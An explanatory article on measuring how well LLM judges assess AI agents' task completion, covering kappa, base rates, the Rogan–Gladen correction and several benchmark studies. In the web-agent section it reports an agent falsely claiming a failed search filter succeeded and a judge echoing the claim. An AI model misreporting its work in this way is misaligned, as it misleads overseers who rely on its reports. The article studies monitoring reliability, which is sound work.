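*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Let *pₒ* be the observed agreement, *h* the share of cases that people call complete and *j* the share that the judge calls complete. If the judge handed out the same number of yeses at random, the expected agreement would be

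*pₑ* = *h* × *j* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *j*),

and kappa is

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Kappa is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For the judge that always returns yes, *h* is 0.9 and *j* is 1, so *pₑ* is 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Ma and colleagues found nearly this situation with a second judge, which checks whether the language model playing the user in their benchmark behaved sensibly. A person decided that the simulated user had behaved sensibly in 90 of 100 runs. The judge passed 73 of those 90 runs, but also 6 of the 10 bad ones. It therefore agreed with the person on 77% of runs, less than the 90% it would have reached by always answering yes. The agreement expected by chance was 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.732, so kappa was only 0.14.

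The judge of task completion agreed with people on 86% of runs, only 9 points more, but its kappa was 0.71. The labellers' average kappa with each other was 0.78, so the judge's agreement with people was fairly close to their agreement with each other.

Kappa still isn't enough to choose a judge, because it treats a false stop and a false continue as equally bad. The team tested four models as judges on the same 100 runs:

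| Judge | Kappa | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.74 | 93% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 73% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 84% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 59% | 4% |

Qwen had the highest kappa, but it accepted 10 of the 56 incomplete runs, compared with 2 for Claude. Ma and colleagues used Claude because they wanted few false positives. A developer whose agent only answers casual questions might reasonably prefer Qwen.

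### The same judge on easy and hard tasks

Take a judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 75%. It recognizes nearly all finished work but also accepts three quarters of unfinished work. Here is what it does with 1,000 cases when 80% of them are complete, and when 30% are:

| | 80% complete | 30% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, judge returns yes | 768 | 288 |
| Complete, judge returns no | 32 | 12 |
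| Incomplete, judge returns yes | 150 | 525 |
| Incomplete, judge returns no | 50 | 175 |
| Agreement with people | 82% | 46% |
| Precision | 84% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The same judge agrees with human labels on 82% of the easy requests but only 46% of the hard ones. A developer who tests it on easy requests would probably be satisfied, then deploy it on hard ones, where it does worse than a coin flip. Kappa changes too, so comparing kappas from sets with different base rates isn't safe. The two error rates stay the same if the cases within each group are about equally difficult to judge.

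The judge accepts 92% of cases on the easy set and 81% on the hard one, although the true success rate falls by 50 percentage points. Anyone who monitors an agent through this judge could miss a large drop in the agent's performance.

### Recovering the true success rate

If the tester knows both error rates, simple algebra can recover the true success rate. Let *q* be the share of cases that the judge accepts, *π* the share that are really complete, *t* the true positive rate and *a* the false positive rate. The judge accepts some complete and some incomplete cases, so

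*q* = *π* × *t* + (1 − *π*) × *a*.

Solving for *π* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*π* = (*q* − *a*) / (*t* − *a*).

On the hard set, the judge accepts 81.3% of cases, so the estimate is

(0.813 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.063 / 0.21 = 0.30,

which is correct.

This worked because the example used the exact error rates. Real ones come from a sample, and dividing by 0.21 magnifies any mistake almost fivefold. If the share of accepted cases is off by 1 point, the estimate is off by 4.8 points. Mistakes in the false positive rate do nearly as much damage here:

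| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 43% |
| 75% (correct) | 30% |
| 80% | 8% |

An error of the same size in the true positive rate affects the estimate less in this example, because most of the cases are incomplete. Measuring a false positive rate of 75% to within 5 points takes about 290 labelled incomplete cases. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and no estimate is possible, because the judge is then as likely to answer yes for an incomplete case as for a complete one.

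On the *MM-ToolSandBox* benchmark, the best agent completed 48.8% of tasks according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ma and colleagues call such figures lower bounds because their judge is strict. Correcting for the judge's error rates on their 100 labelled runs gives a completion rate of about 65%. The true positive rate is based on only 44 complete runs, and the uncertainty in it alone could put the corrected figure anywhere from 56% to 83%. Two other judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen, accepted 53.5% and 58.5% of the same agent's runs, and the corrected figures are 55% and 54%. All three corrected estimates are above half, so the team's conclusion that even the best model completes fewer than half of the tasks may be due to the strict judge.

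The correction estimates a rate for a whole set of runs and can't identify which ones were incomplete. It is useful for reporting an agent's success rate, but not for deciding whether to stop a particular run.

### Judges that approve nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found rates similar to the example's 96% and 75% when models judged feedback on student programs. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts had labelled all the feedback written by six of the models.

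Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted over 75% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this tendency to approve *agreeableness bias*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, accepted 46.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

The bias is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with the typical rates agrees with the experts on about 91% of items, which is less than the 92.5% it would reach by accepting all the feedback.

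Combining the judges helped less than one might hope. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback items were accepted by all 14 judges. A majority vote accepted 81% of the invalid items. Even when four votes were enough to reject an item, the panel accepted 69%, so a panel like this would do little to stop an agent.

It was much better at estimating the overall share of valid feedback. After the team repaired some unreadable verdicts, the four-vote rule estimated this share to within 2.8 points for all six labelled models. The group's errors in the two directions partly cancelled out, which is enough for a good average but does nothing for the individual item. (About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or badly formatted at first. Without the repairs, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points.)

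Jain and colleagues then corrected for the bias. Their method applies the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to every pair of judge and feedback writer at once. With 14 of each, there are 196 observed acceptance rates. A program searches for the 14 true shares of valid feedback and the 28 error rates that best fit these rates, while human labels for some of the writers keep the solution realistic. Without labels, the worst estimate was off by 15.8 points. With labels for five writers, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average.

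The paper describes this as twice as accurate as the best vote, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable. The 2.8 points is the largest error among six writers, while the 1.2 points is the average error over tests that each had only one writer left to predict. The true shares were also close together, from 86.5% to 95.4%. Predicting each writer's share from the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The correction beat that guess, but the data don't show how well it works when one model is much worse than the rest.

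Giving feedback on homework is also a different task from completing a request, and Jain and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other fields. The studies that test judges on agents' work have found lower false positive rates.

### Three scores for GPT-3.5

Some of the first tests of this kind used ToolBench, the set of requests from the ToolLLM project. OpenBMB's *ToolEval Leaderboard* reports that its ChatGPT judge agreed with people 87.1% of the time on whether an agent had passed. The project concluded that the judge was credible.

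Later tests of GPT-3.5, the model behind that judge, gave lower figures. Du and colleagues compared judges with people on AnyTool's answers to one group of ToolBench requests. GPT-3.5 agreed with the people 73.9% of the time and GPT-4 96.5%, so the team used GPT-4 as the judge. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had three people label 50 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 68% of them and GPT-4 Turbo on 74%.

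The 96.5% agreement is more impressive than most such figures because GPT-4 passed 52.2% of AnyTool's answers to that group of requests. If the labelled sample was typical, a judge that always gave the same verdict would have agreed with people at most about 56% of the time. The result also eases the worry about GPT-4 scoring runs that it had controlled. If it disagreed with people on 3.5% of answers, its pass rate for that group can't be off by more than 3.5 points.

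The gap between 96.5% and 74% is too large to be chance alone. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4, different agents' answers and different labellers, and the published results don't separate their effects. The 74% is based on only 50 answers, so its confidence interval is about 60% to 84%, which is too wide to establish that GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-3.5.

ToolBench's rule of counting "non-solvable" requests as passes, which gave randomly picked tools a near-perfect score, also distorted ordinary comparisons. Guo and colleagues ran two agents on the same 200 requests. One followed a single line of reasoning, and the other could go back and try another route:

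| | Single line of reasoning | Able to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged solved | 19 | 17 |
| Requests judged unsolvable | 23 | 68 |
| Pass rate | 33.0% | 50.5% |

The second agent seemed far better, although the judge marked two fewer of its requests as solved. Both agents received the same requests, and the second agent's whole advantage came from changes in which ones the judge labeled solvable.

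To fix this, Guo and colleagues had three models vote once on which of the 1,100 requests were solvable, kept 765, and from then on scored only the answers. Every agent is now tested on the same requests. Some of these are probably unsolvable, since the three models were right about solvability only 71% to 82% of the time.

### Judges of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. Six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, so they had more information than the judges. For the runs that two people labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

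The best of the 12 judges by precision, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, scored 69.8%, so about 3 in 10 of the runs it accepted were failures. Its true positive rate was 83.1%.

Lù and colleagues focus on precision because they want to use accepted runs as training data. The false positive rate matters more for a judge that controls an agent, and it can be calculated from the published figures for three of the task sets. WebArena uses copies of ordinary websites, VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and WorkArena++ consists of long tasks in office software.

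| GPT-4o as judge | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded, according to experts | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| Precision | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| True positive rate | 89% | 86% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 20% | 6% |

The judge's precision is the same on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, but its false positive rate is more than three times as high on VisualWebArena. On WorkArena++, the judge accepted few of the failed runs, but so few runs succeeded that failures still made up over a third of the runs it accepted. Precision alone therefore doesn't show that the judge was more lenient on VisualWebArena.

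The official checking programs had the opposite weakness. Their precision was 83.8%, but they marked only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful. One program rejected "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name.

The judge's error rates can also differ between agents. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of runs and the agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, in 33.3%. The judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reverses the order. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix this because it assumes the same error rates for every agent, and the judge was clearly more lenient with the Qwen agent. With the judge's average error rates on WebArena, the correction gives 40% for GPT-4o and 44% for Qwen.

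Ma and colleagues also found that Qwen, as the judge, rated agents from its own family 6.8 points higher than Gemini did, and other agents 1.3 points higher. A tester comparing agents should therefore label some runs from each.

Lù and colleagues also examined some of the judges' mistakes. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal and put it in the shopping cart but didn't buy it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it. In another run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Both are false successes, which confident wording can make harder to notice.

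### A judge that works between steps

Those studies tested verdicts on finished runs. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) also tested verdicts used while the agent was still working. Their web agent divides a task into subgoals, such as choosing a theme park and then opening its list of deals. After the agent works on a subgoal, GPT-5 nano reads the actions so far and the current page and judges whether the subgoal has been achieved. Depending on the verdict, the agent moves on, tries again or makes a new plan.

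The researchers labelled 50 of these checks and agreed with the judge on 41 (82%). They agreed with 43 of 50 verdicts on whole tasks (86%). With samples this small, the confidence intervals run from about 69% to 90% for the checks and from about 74% to 93% for the whole-task verdicts.

Aghzal and colleagues report that the judge made nine mistakes, but not how many were false positives, meaning incomplete subgoals judged complete. For a judge in a live loop, that split matters more than the total. If 25 of the 50 subgoals were incomplete and all nine mistakes were false positives, the false positive rate would be 36%, and the agent would often build on steps it hadn't finished. If all nine were complete subgoals judged incomplete, the rate would be zero and the agent would only repeat some work.

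A plan also contains several checks. The agent's plans written in ordinary language had 5.5 subgoals on average. If each verdict is correct 82% of the time and the errors are independent, five verdicts are all correct only 37% of the time.

### A judge with no false positives

One judge made no false positives at all in its test. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge merge conflicts, which arise when two programmers change the same lines of code and someone has to combine the changes. People had already labelled the results of five older merging tools as acceptable or not. On 292 of these results, the judge did as follows:

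| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 117 | 64 |
| People reject | 0 | 111 |

The judge's precision was 100%, but its true positive rate was only 64.6%. Its agreement with human labels was 78%, lower than for the web checks that Aghzal and colleagues labelled, but this judge would be much safer for deciding when to stop.

Finding no errors in 111 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.7%. That is the upper limit of the 95% interval under a common rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of cases. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because several tools often worked on the same conflict, so the cases weren't independent.

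The judge also had the unusual advantage of seeing the original developer's solution in its prompt, so it only had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. A judge deciding whether a flight request was completed has no correct itinerary to compare against.

Shen also tried a judge that wasn't given the developer's solution. On 20 simple conflicts that people had labeled, it accepted 15 of the 16 good results and 2 of the 4 bad ones. It was right on 85% of cases, compared with 80% for accepting everything. Four bad results are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that much of the strict judge's precision came from having the developer's solution.

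Even the strict judge accepted some invalid code when Shen used it to score 132 new solutions written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A simple program found five solutions that either couldn't be parsed or declared the same thing twice, and the judge had accepted four of them. These aren't mistakes by the standard of the first test, because the judge was supposed to compare meaning, not check syntax. But a developer couldn't use the code, and a test of the judge's precision didn't reveal this problem.

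### Why the figures differ

The table compares the main results. For the web agents, it uses GPT-4o's verdicts on WebArena.

| Test | Agreement | Complete or valid cases | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, typical judge | about 91% | 92% | over 96% | over 75% |
| Ma and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 44% | 73% | 4% |
| Aghzal and colleagues, subgoals | 82% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
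| Lù and colleagues, WebArena | 81% | 38% | 89% | 24% |
| Shen, with the developer's solution | 78% | 62% | 65% | 0% |

The judges that agree most with human labels also have the highest false positive rates, and the judge that agrees least has the lowest. Base rates partly explain this. When 92% of cases are valid, a judge that accepts all of them still agrees with the human labels 92% of the time. When 62% are acceptable, rejecting a third of the acceptable ones lowers agreement by about 21 percentage points.

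The judges' false positive rates run from 0% to over 75%. Base rates don't explain this range, but the evidence each judge had probably explains a good part of it. Shen's judge had a correct solution to compare with. Ma and colleagues gave their judge a list of completion criteria and the changes in the apps' databases, and told it to trust tool outputs but not the agent's claims. The judge on WebArena had the agent's reasoning and actions and the final page, so an agent that misread the screen could mislead it.

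The evidence given to judges can't fully explain their accuracy, though. Jain and colleagues gave their judges the student's code, a corrected version and the test results, and most still accepted three quarters of the invalid feedback. That task may be harder, because a comment can identify the right line but give the wrong reason. The choice of model also matters. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, false positive rates ranged from 4% to 18% across judge models given the same 100 runs and the same instructions.

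Labellers also applied different standards. Jain and colleagues' experts counted unnecessary but harmless comments as valid. The labels Shen used record whether a merge was acceptable, but the judge was prompted to decide whether it matched the developer's choice, so some of the 64 rejected merges may be good solutions that the developer didn't pick. A flight agent's developer would face the same problem if one labeller accepted "flight B, $104" as a complete answer and another required the reply to mention the bag.
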